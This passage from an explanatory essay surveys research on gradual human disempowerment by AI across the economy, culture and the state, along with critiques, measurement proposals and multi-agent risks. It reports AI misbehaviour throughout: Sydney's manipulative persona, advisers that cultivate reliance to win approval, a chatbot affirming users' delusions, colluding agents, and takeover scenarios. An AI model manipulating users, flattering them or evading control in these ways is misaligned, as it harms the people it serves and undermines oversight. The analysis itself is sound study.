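Their early example was Sydney, a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. It was moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and companies trained later models partly on those texts. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other developers, including Meta's Llama 3.1. Kulveit and colleagues said the harm was small. The case shows that AI output can return through training data, but Sydney spread mostly because people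 found it entertaining or disturbing, so it is weak evidence that an idea could spread without a human audience.

Speed would be a separate danger even if people still chose what to read and watch. AI could test huge numbers of messages to find the ones that best exploit human biases, including more persuasive conspiracy theories and more extreme political doctrines. Societies have usually had years to learn to resist something new and harmful, as they slowly did with spam email.

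People would have good reasons to let AI into their cultural lives anyway. An AI companion, tutor or therapist can offer something like unlimited patience at any hour, which few people get from their friends. Once enough conversation and entertainment passes through AI, anyone who avoids it misses out. Kulveit and colleagues thought people might eventually be unable to take part in some areas of culture without AI, much as they already need lawyers to deal with the courts.

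"Gradual Disempowerment" illustrates relative disempowerment in culture with the example of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, yet their cultures are marginal within the states they live in. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish but become unimportant. In absolute disempowerment, culture changes too quickly for people to follow or becomes hostile to them. Ideologies that would once have died out with their followers could survive among machines, and rival networks of AI systems could use people as a resource in disputes that those people barely understand.

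Culture is the hardest of the three systems to judge, because it shapes what people want. If AI changed people's tastes and then satisfied them completely, culture would still count as aligned under a definition based on preferences. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged part of this difficulty, noting that many past societies would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. They replied that one can still examine how cultural patterns affect people's welfare, which relies on a standard other than preference.

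### The state: taxes, soldiers and law

States have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argued that this need did much to make states more responsive to them. A government that wanted productive workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. They thought the same pressure had helped South Korea and Taiwan. Autocratic governments there invested in education and the rule of law, and both became democracies about two generations later.

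*Gradual Disempowerment* compares a state that needs its citizens less to a rentier state, which lives largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Citizens of a rentier state pay little or no tax and take less part in politics, and the government can use the outside income to keep the elite and the army loyal. If AI companies produced most of a country's wealth, their taxes could serve the same purpose as oil revenue.

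The comparison with oil states is useful but inconclusive. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. A country's institutions when the new money arrives may therefore matter a great deal, and democracies would enter an AI economy with strong ones. But every oil state still needs human police officers, judges and administrators, so none shows what a government would do if it needed almost nobody.

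Soldiers and police officers restrain a government in two ways. They come from the population, so a government that harms the population too badly risks a coup or an uprising that its security forces won't stop. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could let a government find and stop a protest movement before it grew.

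Law depends on people too, since officials and judges use discretion when they apply it. If AI drafted and interpreted most legislation, the law might become so complicated that citizens could not use it without AI.

Governments would have strong motives to automate, because they would fear falling behind rival states, could run their administration more cheaply, and would gain more control over their own staff. AI systems that a government successfully controls do not take bribes, build up their own power or resist on principle. A more obedient system is more useful to a ruler who wants to ignore the public, so research that only makes AI obey its operator would not protect citizens from such a ruler.

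Relative disempowerment by the state could look like good government. Crime and petty corruption fall, public services improve, and elections continue. But politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says, and protest achieves little because the state no longer needs the protesters to cooperate. Under absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance or a threat. Citizens live under rules they cannot understand, and officials remove humans from government decisions because human involvement is slow or a security risk.

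Whether the relative version is an existential catastrophe depends on whether people could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By this definition, a country that could still vote to take its courts back from AI would not be permanently disempowered, however many cases AI decided. The paper adds that deciding which kinds of influence matter involves value judgements. Kulveit and colleagues counted even a comfortable version as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward the ends it chose.

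### Following redistribution through the argument

The fifth claim is that the connections that let economies, cultures and states correct one another can also spread a failure. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion influences governments. But the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

A remedy can also cause trouble. Suppose AI has replaced most workers, and the government responds by taxing the AI companies and paying every citizen an income. This solves the immediate problem, because people can buy food and pay rent. But citizens now depend on the state for money, whereas the state used to depend on them for it.

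A hypothetical example shows how much leverage people could lose this way. If a government raises 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people and half of them refuse to pay, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and people contribute only 10 per cent of revenue, the same revolt reduces revenue by 5 per cent. The government could also stop paying benefits to the protesters, and if those benefits cost more than 5 per cent of its revenue, it would end up with more money than before the revolt.

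Citizens in this position depend on the state to keep treating them well while automation gives it less reason to. Kulveit and colleagues described this as shifting the burden, since the government takes on aligning the economy while its own alignment weakens. They thought other remedies might also shift the burden. Governments could protect people from harmful AI-made culture, but would then have great power over what people may say and hear. Giving voters more direct power would protect against a bad government, but would leave the state more exposed if AI had distorted what voters believe.

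The redistribution argument shows that citizens would lose one source of influence, but they have others. Retired people in many democracies live partly on state pensions and pay less tax than workers, yet political parties compete for their support because they vote. Their votes protect them as long as officials count the votes honestly, judges enforce the result and soldiers accept it. So the catastrophe requires several of these supports to fail at about the same time, which is the kind of failure the sixth claim emphasises.

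Kulveit and colleagues expected this because the same incentives act on all three systems. AI companies already lobby against some kinds of regulation, states already race one another in AI research, and some people who love their AI companions want to reduce the stigma around those relationships. Each group is pursuing an ordinary interest, and nobody has to plan the result.

### What they proposed

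*Gradual Disempowerment* states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and sorts the possible responses into four groups.

The first is measurement, and their suggestions were fairly specific:

| System | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions that AI mainly makes; the amount of money AI spends without supervision |
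| Culture | The share of widely read or watched material that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how well AI can sway emotions or invent ideologies |
| State | The complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them; the use of AI in courts, policy and security forces; how much democratic procedures still affect results |

"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposed tracking AI's part in activities that turn power in one system into power in another, such as lobbying. Measuring the fraction of decisions that AI makes would fill the largest gap in the business surveys of 2026, which mostly record whether a firm uses AI. But companies would have to decide what counts as a decision that AI "mainly" made, since a manager who approves 500 AI recommendations a day has formally made all 500 decisions.

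The second group of proposals would limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of property, and tax AI revenue to support people and pay for human participation in important industries. Kulveit and colleagues expected these limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to evade it. If only some countries adopt the rules, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Their objection to redistribution would also apply to the tax.

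The third group would strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, legal and scientific work by AI that people can understand, better forecasting, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests at machine speed. The delegates are perhaps the most direct answer to competition, since people could take part in the economy without slowing it down. But they would have to be faithful to the people they represent, so this remedy depends on alignment research, which Kulveit and colleagues considered insufficient by itself.

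*Gradual Disempowerment* called its last group of proposals ecosystem alignment, meaning research on how a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems could keep serving human ends. This field hardly exists yet. The paper acknowledged that nobody had a convincing picture of a good future in which very capable AI did most of the work and people kept real influence.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

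A year earlier, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had also argued that an AI catastrophe could build up slowly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), later revised for *Philosophical Studies*, she contrasted this accumulative catastrophe with a decisive one, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or cripples humanity. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

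Her example is set in 2040 and combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people cannot organise a recovery because they no longer believe their governments or one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

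Kasirzadeh used systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to explain why the order matters. In a healthy society, when one area is disturbed, the others counteract the disturbance. Each new harm in her scenario weakens their ability to do this, so a blackout that people would have survived in 2025 becomes fatal in 2040.

She considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replied that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic does show how fast a local crisis can become global. But the world recovered from the worst of it, so the example gives little support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent, which is what makes the risk existential.

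Kasirzadeh also wanted to bring together two groups of researchers who often disagreed: those concerned with present harms such as misinformation and those concerned with extinction. If small harms can add up to an existential one, both groups are studying parts of the same process. She proposed central control over the most advanced AI and many specialised bodies to monitor their own sectors and share warnings, as financial regulators do when looking for risks to the whole banking system.

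*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of both accounts, classes them together as gradual scenarios. Both involve a slow build-up and no single culprit, but they describe nearly opposite conditions. In Kasirzadeh's account, society breaks down. In that of Kulveit and colleagues, the economy may grow and services may improve while people matter less and less. A regulator watching for blackouts, crashes and riots might therefore notice the breakdown Kasirzadeh describes but miss gradual disempowerment entirely.

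### What came from the earlier stories

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged that much of their argument had precedents. They cited Bostrom's 2002 description of a slow catastrophe in which evolution erodes human values, Alexander's ascended economy, and Christiano's "What failure looks like". Critch's Production Web had already included competition, prosperity that hides the danger, and machines that end up with no reason to keep people alive. Critch had also become more worried. In 2021 he gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quoted, he put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI at 50 per cent, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040.

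| Account | What drives it | What people see along the way | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch's Production Web | Competition between automated companies | Cheap goods and generous retirement packages | Companies use up what humans need to live |
| Christiano's story of outer misalignment | Machines that learn to make results look good | Frauds, each followed by a successful fix | Machines seize the sensors and data centres |
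| Kasirzadeh | Many harms that weaken society | Unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks | A shock causes a permanent collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | Possibly growth and better services | People permanently lose influence, and may die out |

The main addition is implicit alignment, the idea that economies and governments served ordinary people because they needed them. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano had asked at what point an obedient automated company would turn against its owners, and Critch struggled to answer. Kulveit and colleagues looked instead at the institutions around the company. On this view, an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants while most people, who are not its operator, lose the influence they had because they were needed.

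"Gradual Disempowerment" gives culture and the state as much weight as the economy. In Critch's story, regulators fail because they are slow or because other countries undercut them. In this paper, the regulators' own motives may change as well. The paper also has a more developed account than the 2021 posts of how remedies can create new dependence.

Critch and Christiano told stories with identifiable steps, so readers could point to the step they doubted. Kulveit and colleagues instead described pressures that act on whole societies, without a worked example that runs from the present to the loss of control. This makes their argument more general but harder to test, because many different events would fit it.

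### The conference version

In July 2025 the argument appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. The preprint's subtitle referred to "systemic existential risks from incremental AI development", while the title of the conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), states outright that humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment. The conference version is 11 pages long and the preprint 23, though the layouts differ.

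The conference abstract makes the same argument as the preprint, with small changes of wording. It refers to implicit alignment with human "preferences" instead of human "interests". This fits the paper's definition of alignment better, but it sharpens the problem with culture, since AI that reshaped people's preferences could satisfy them and still harm their interests. The fourth claim is also more direct. In the preprint, AI might pursue bad outcomes more aggressively to the extent that social systems reward them, while in the later abstract, AI may amplify "existing misalignments". The conference's page for *Position* reprints the preprint's executive summary almost word for word as a summary for general readers, including the admission that nobody has a plausible plan.

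ICML accepted the gradual disempowerment paper as a position paper. Wagstaff (2024), in *ICML 2025 Call for Position Papers (due Jan. 30, 2025)*, explained that such papers argue for a view about what people should do, while research papers report advances already made. ICML asked reviewers to consider whether a paper supported its position with clear reasoning, addressed an important topic, and dealt with alternative views, and told them they need not agree with the position. Acceptance therefore means that reviewers thought the argument was worth discussing, not that they expected people to lose control.

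## Would people with obedient AI still lose control? The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments even if every AI system obeyed its operator. Some critics doubt this would happen with obedient systems. Others think that people would keep their influence by owning the machines, or that people would rebel. In 2026 several researchers also tried to define and measure loss of control, though they usually measured something narrower than Kulveit and colleagues had described.

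### Would an obedient adviser warn its user?

Christiano and Kosoy's 2021 argument against Critch also applies here. If an AI system serves its user well, the user can ask it where things are heading. A translator can ask whether anyone will need her in ten years and what she should do before then. Millions of people can ask similar questions, and their systems can negotiate an agreement that those people could never have organised alone. If people lose control anyway, their AI systems must have failed to warn or help them, so the catastrophe would still require misaligned AI.

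The account in *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can see what is happening and still be unable to stop it. Good advice helps people use the influence they have, but it doesn't give them more. If the translator's adviser tells her that her union will lose its bargaining power in five years, she can use that power before then, but her employer has an adviser too.

The objection is strong when the disaster would hurt everyone. If automated companies were about to use up the world's oxygen, as in Critch's Production Web, every owner's adviser would give the same warning and every owner would have a reason to stop. The objection is weaker when some people would gain. A company's owners may prosper in an economy that no longer needs most workers, and their obedient systems will help them. The objection therefore counts more against predictions of human extinction than against predictions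 that most people will lose their influence to a few.

Advice also helps only people who think about it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modelled a person who comes to rely on an AI system that can do nothing except give advice. His everyday example is a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later could not work out the route alone. In each round of the model, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what he or she would have done anyway. The probability changes from round to round:

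ε (next round) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how much the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With invented values of 0.05 for η and 0.02 for δ, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 37 per cent of the time after ten rounds and 63 per cent after thirty, and the share levels off at about 71 per cent. If the system then stops encouraging reliance, the share takes about 34 rounds to halve.

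Oberman asked what a system would do if its reward were the person's approval in each round. Encouraging reliance brings more reward later, so it is worthwhile for the system only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the system's best strategy is never to encourage reliance in a session of 15 rounds, but to do so in a session of 16. Testers who tried only short sessions would see nothing wrong. Checking each message for bad advice would not help, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person already planned to do. Oberman found that a fixed cap on influence limits how much security the person can lose, and that resetting the system's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, but neither measure restores what the person has already lost.

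The adviser in this model is not obedient in Christiano's sense, since it maximises approval rather than the person's welfare. The harm comes from training a system on the wrong goal, and to that extent the model supports the objection. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from an odd recommendation that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. Someone who asks an adviser about her declining influence is using advice in this way. Because the model has one person and one adviser, it cannot show whether a society could escape this outcome by bargaining.

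### What people do with a real chatbot

Douglas and Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, also worked on *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers called a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts in ways that don't fit their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, then send the comment even though it expresses a different view. Researchers usually can't see a person's values in a transcript, so they mostly rated the potential for this kind of harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations.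 A more capable one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe and looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user regretting that they sent a message the chatbot had written.

| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076 per cent, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048 per cent, or about 1 in 2,100 |
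| Signs that the user had acted against his or her own values | 0.018 per cent, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | About 1 in 300 |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. In some of the worst cases, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people sent word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

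The user ratings are most relevant to the dispute about advisers. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. If a company trains a chatbot on such ratings, the chatbot may tell people what they want to hear, much like the adviser in Oberman's model. The objection depends on people choosing the adviser that warns them, and these ratings suggest that many won't. Sharma and colleagues also considered that people may really like to defer.

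In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. The cause is unclear because the kinds of people who submit ratings may have changed.

The automatic ratings are fairly rough. Claude's rating was within one step of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four steps, and this measure counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". The count of actual harm is probably too low, since a person who regrets following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

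A larger difficulty is that the study doesn't measure people's influence over society. A woman with accurate beliefs who votes according to her own values counts as empowered, even if officials ignore her vote. Sharma and colleagues also don't count lost skills as disempowerment unless people need those skills to understand the world or act on their values. Their example is navigating by the stars, which few people need now that they have satellite navigation. But people who can no longer do a job have lost the bargaining power that came with it, so a society could do well on every measure in the study and still be far along the path that Kulveit and colleagues described.

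Sharma and colleagues suggested how the two might connect. Before people have to compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less faithfully, more and more important work will drift away from what people want. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the study has no data on such competition.

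### Could people simply own the machines?

People who no longer work could still own the companies that replaced them. An obedient AI manager would run a company for its shareholders, who could dismiss it if it did badly. People without jobs would not need a large share of the new wealth. If the economy grew tenfold and they received a fifth of its output, they would have twice what the whole world produces today. Governments could also give them a share by taxing the companies.

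Millidge disputed this in a 2025 essay, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He described the hope that humanity will become a rentier class, living well off what it owns while contributing little or nothing to the economy. He granted that this was possible, and perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view, but denied that ownership would guarantee it. He compared humanity's position to that of the English landowners who lost power during the Industrial Revolution, a comparison that Kulveit and colleagues borrowed.

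That can happen without anyone taking the landowners' property. Suppose landowners have 99 per cent of a country's wealth and newcomers have 1 per cent. If the landowners' wealth grows by 4 per cent a year and the newcomers' by 30 per cent, the newcomers are as rich as the landowners after about 21 years. By then the landowners' wealth has more than doubled, so they may not have noticed a problem until it was too late to do much about it.

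However, landowners could buy shares in factories, and workers today can buy shares in AI companies. Millidge's comparison works only if the old owners cannot or do not invest in whatever is growing fastest. Obedient AI systems also would not compete for wealth for themselves, so the newcomers in an AI economy would be the people who controlled the most productive systems. If AI is obedient, the comparison gives more reason to fear that most people will lose out to a small group than that humanity will lose out to machines.

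Owners also depend on whoever enforces their rights. A share certificate has value because courts recognise it and police enforce the courts' decisions. If a government had automated its courts and police and no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes, citizens' property would be safe only as long as the people in charge chose to respect it. Taxing AI companies has a similar weakness, since citizens would depend on the state for their income. Widely shared ownership would still help, because many owners would have money to hire lawyers, fund campaigns and support candidates while courts and elections still worked.

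### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected in *Why do we need social singularity* that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people who dislike a change organise against it. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. People have already responded to AI with hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and industrial action by writers. Jedlička thought future protesters might be better organised than the machine-breakers, because many of the workers at risk of losing their jobs are highly skilled.

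He expected societies to divide over AI. People who earn their living from AI companies might form what he called an "AI-loyalist" bloc, while those who lost jobs or independence might form a movement against it. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union, with its long tradition of protecting workers, might cope better with job losses, while the Chinese government could keep tighter control over how companies use AI. These differences weaken the claim that disempowerment would be worldwide, although countries that restrict AI could fall behind.

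Kulveit and colleagues allowed for some correction but expected it to weaken as institutions came to need people less and automated their security forces. Jedlička's own examples fit this account fairly well. He accepted that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, since factory owners could carry on without them. A writers' strike, by contrast, can hurt a film studio because the studio still needs writers.

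The timing of protest would then be very important, as a made-up formula can show. Suppose that anger rises with the share of work that AI does, *a*, and that protesters' bargaining power falls by the same amount. The force of protest is then

*a* × (1 − *a*)

which is greatest when AI does half the work. If a government gives way only when the result is above 0.2, protesters can succeed while AI does between about 28 and 72 per cent of the work. If AI takes over five percentage points of all work each year, they have about nine years to succeed. If it takes over twenty points a year, they have a little more than two.

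Jedlička's idea of a "social singularity" changes this calculation. He used the term for a point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. He compared this to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money, although a prediction about AI could instead prevent the outcome it describes. In the formula, anger could then rise before job losses, so protest could be strongest at the start, when employers still need nearly everyone.

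Sahoo's (2026) workshop paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, presents the purest form of the kind of scenario that Jedlička criticised. It simulates governments that rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The governments concentrate on dramatic crises, neglect slower problems and gradually lose the experts who could deal with them. Within 15 to 20 simulated years, people's ability to govern falls too low to recover. Giving people ways to contest decisions and reserving some attention for high-impact problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years but does not prevent it.

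These figures show how long a decline takes in a simulation where Sahoo assumed that short-sighted priorities, lost expertise and outdated values all reinforce one another. They are not forecasts based on how governments have behaved. Sahoo's proposed remedies, such as prevention budgets that politicians cannot divert and decisions that only people may make, are meant to add the missing check on this cycle.

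Jedlička conceded that protest can backfire, since the existing order may become stronger for decades if a government suppresses it. He also thought events could follow the gradual disempowerment story for a long time before unrest broke out, and he did not offer a full method for predicting when protest would succeed. His objection is convincing against the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, but a society can resist and still lose control.

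### Would a takeover come first?

Alexander doubted his own ascended economy scenario because he thought a superintelligence would probably come first. The same objection applies to gradual disempowerment. Courts, armies and large companies change slowly, so it could take decades for people to lose their place in them. If AI improves quickly, some system may be able to seize power well before then, and preventing that would be more urgent.

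The force of this objection depends on how likely a takeover is each year. If gradual disempowerment takes 20 years, the chance that no takeover happens in that time is 82 per cent when the yearly risk is 1 per cent, 36 per cent when it is 5 per cent, and 12 per cent when it is 10 per cent. People who disagree about the speed of AI progress may therefore rank the two dangers very differently, even if they agree about how each would work.

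The objection also drops the assumption that AI systems are obedient, because obedient systems would not seize power for themselves. They could still help people seize it. A general planning a coup today has to persuade thousands of soldiers to take part, but a general with an obedient automated army would not. Such a coup would be a sudden loss of control without misaligned AI, and it would be easier in a country that had already automated much of its army and police.

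A slow handover can also make a takeover by misaligned systems easier, since systems that already run power grids, banks and supply chains would have less left to seize. Jedlička thought takeover attempts and slower changes might happen at the same time. So someone who expects a takeover first may reasonably start with that problem, but still has a reason to oppose the handover.

### Counting who decides

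All these objections are partly about how much influence people have at a given moment, and there is no agreed way to measure it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) proposed a measure based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question when they agree, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux suggested tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

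They identified three ways in which AI can reduce human influence. Disenfranchisement removes people from a decision. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a share in the decision. Agenda control lets AI systems shape which options people see. The table applies all three to an invented committee of nine people that decides by majority vote.

| What changes | Smallest group that can decide | Who can form it |
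|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Five | Any five people |
| Disenfranchisement: six people lose their seats | Two | Any two of the three people left |
| AI enfranchisement: AI systems take four of the nine seats | Five | People alone, but only if all five agree |
| AI enfranchisement: AI systems take five of the nine seats | Five | The AI systems alone |
| Agenda control: nine people vote on options that an AI system has chosen | Five | Any five people |

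The first and last rows have the same entries, so counting votes cannot detect agenda control. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle of the three. People would not know about the options that the system had left out. In the full text, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, he suggested watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. These measures are practical but can be hard to interpret. If doctors rarely overrule a diagnostic system, they may have stopped thinking, or the system may nearly always be right.

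Moon and Boudreaux also described the end state of the process, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. This might be permanent, since the coalition would also decide any proposal to change the rules. A single minimal coalition can include everyone, as in a jury that must reach a unanimous verdict, or only one person, as in a dictatorship. Researchers would therefore have to look at who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

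The model would be much harder to apply to a whole society than to a committee, because somebody would first have to list the decisions that matter and everyone who takes part in them. Millions of people influence the price of bread, for example. People also have influence outside formal procedures. A dictator's subjects belong to no decisive coalition, yet they have sometimes brought down the dictator by refusing to work or fight.

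### Is a comfortable loss an existential catastrophe?

If people hand over most decisions to AI and stay rich, healthy and content, it is not obvious that anything terrible has happened. People already defer to doctors and pilots, and Sharma and colleagues accepted that deference is not harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. People who freely hand over tedious decisions and live better as a result have arguably used their power well.

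*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes a takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. On this account, AI systems could gain power without people losing it. For instance, a hospital's AI system might take control of scheduling every operation without reducing patients' say in their treatment.

Oberman's definition of power leads to the opposite conclusion. He drew on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, even power that nobody uses. In his model, a person's power is what they can still secure whatever the adviser recommends. Suppose that someone would achieve 60 points of wellbeing alone, and now follows an adviser 70 per cent of the time. If good advice is worth 100 points and the worst advice is worth nothing, this person gets 88 points from a kind adviser but can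 count on only 18. People who care mainly about welfare will see this as an improvement, but those who share Pettit's view will object that the person is much less secure than before.

The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, published by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki in October 2026, is whether people have any realistic way to regain their influence, regardless of how well they live. Handing over authority is only the first step. People must then lose meaningful control, and then their means of getting it back. The Sienickis treat each step as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

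By this test, the comfortable society has suffered an existential catastrophe only if it could not take decisions back from AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommended that organisations assess whether they could return decisions to people, and that they keep the expertise they would need to do so. A hospital could, for example, have its doctors work without AI for a week each year. If they struggled, the hospital would know that it was losing the ability to go back. But it could still train new doctors, so one bad week would not show that the loss was permanent. Likewise, a society that has trouble taking decisions back today might still manage it in twenty years.

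## Many agents built on similar models, 2025 and 2026

A hospital whose doctors can no longer work without AI might use a second AI system to check the first. This gives little protection if both systems make the same mistakes, which they may well do, because a few companies train the most capable models and many products run on copies of them. In 2025, researchers measured how similar different models' mistakes are. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, most of them apparently running the same model, joined an attack that nobody had told them to make.

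### Why copying makes groups of agents important

Training a leading model is very expensive but copying it is easy, so a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of copies. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) concluded that groups of agents would be central to any future in which AI transforms the economy. They use "agent" to mean an AI system that pursues goals with some independence.

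They also expected, much as Hendrycks had, that agents would have a competitive advantage if they acted without waiting for a person. As firms deploy more of these agents, the agents will interact more often. Firms can run copies of open-weight models without a developer's permission, and these models are only months behind the best closed ones.

The report appeared in February 2025, a month after "Gradual Disempowerment". Its 44 authors included Kulveit, Kasirzadeh and several researchers from Google DeepMind, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. They left out dangers that a single AI system could pose in much the same way, including the basic problem of aligning it. Like Critch in 2021, they argued that aligning each agent with its own user would not prevent conflict between users whose interests differ, but they wanted more concrete, smaller-scale examples than his.

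Developers mostly test their systems one at a time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several dangers that such tests cannot predict, including agents working together to get around rules that apply to each of them and errors spreading from one agent to the next.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sorted failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

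Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on driving rules. One learned the American rule of moving to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned to move to the left, as in India. Another model described road scenes to them. Before this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. Afterwards they failed in 31 of 40, although each was following a sensible rule. Similarity helped the two models, since they coordinated well until they learned different rules.

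Conflict happens when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. For example, AI systems managing rival fishing fleets might obey their owners and each catch as much as possible until no fish are left, even though every owner would have earned more under an agreed limit. Critch's flash war is another example of conflict, but a much faster one.

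Agents collude when they cooperate although people want them to compete. If pricing software at two petrol stations keeps both prices high, drivers pay more, even if the owners have never spoken to each other. Hammond and colleagues used the German petrol market as a case study of collusion between algorithms.

They expected miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, but thought that conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may pursue their own side's interests more effectively. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, similarly argues that shared technical standards can reduce miscoordination, but that agents may collude or fight despite their safety training if they gain enough from it. That prediction assumes that agents consistently maximise some measure of success, which today's language models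 may not do.

Hammond and colleagues also identified seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

| Risk factor | How it can lead to failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, so they may misjudge or deceive one another |
| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour agents with harmful traits |
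| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in feedback loops, as in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others believe, or commit themselves to threats by mistake |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has alone |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers can use many agents at once, or spread an attack from one agent to others |

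Emergent agency matters for the argument about a decisive lead because a group of agents might have the general ability that Bostrom imagined in one system. A coding agent, a research agent and a purchasing agent might run a company together even if none could do so alone. A developer that tested each one separately would not see general ability in any of them. *Institutional AI* calls the resulting problem "distributional AGI safety" in its subtitle.

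The report lists correlated failure under network effects, although copies of one model that share a flaw can fail together without affecting one another.

### What a second checker is worth

Suppose that two AI systems check the same work for faults, and each misses 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. If their mistakes are correlated, the share that both miss is

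*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

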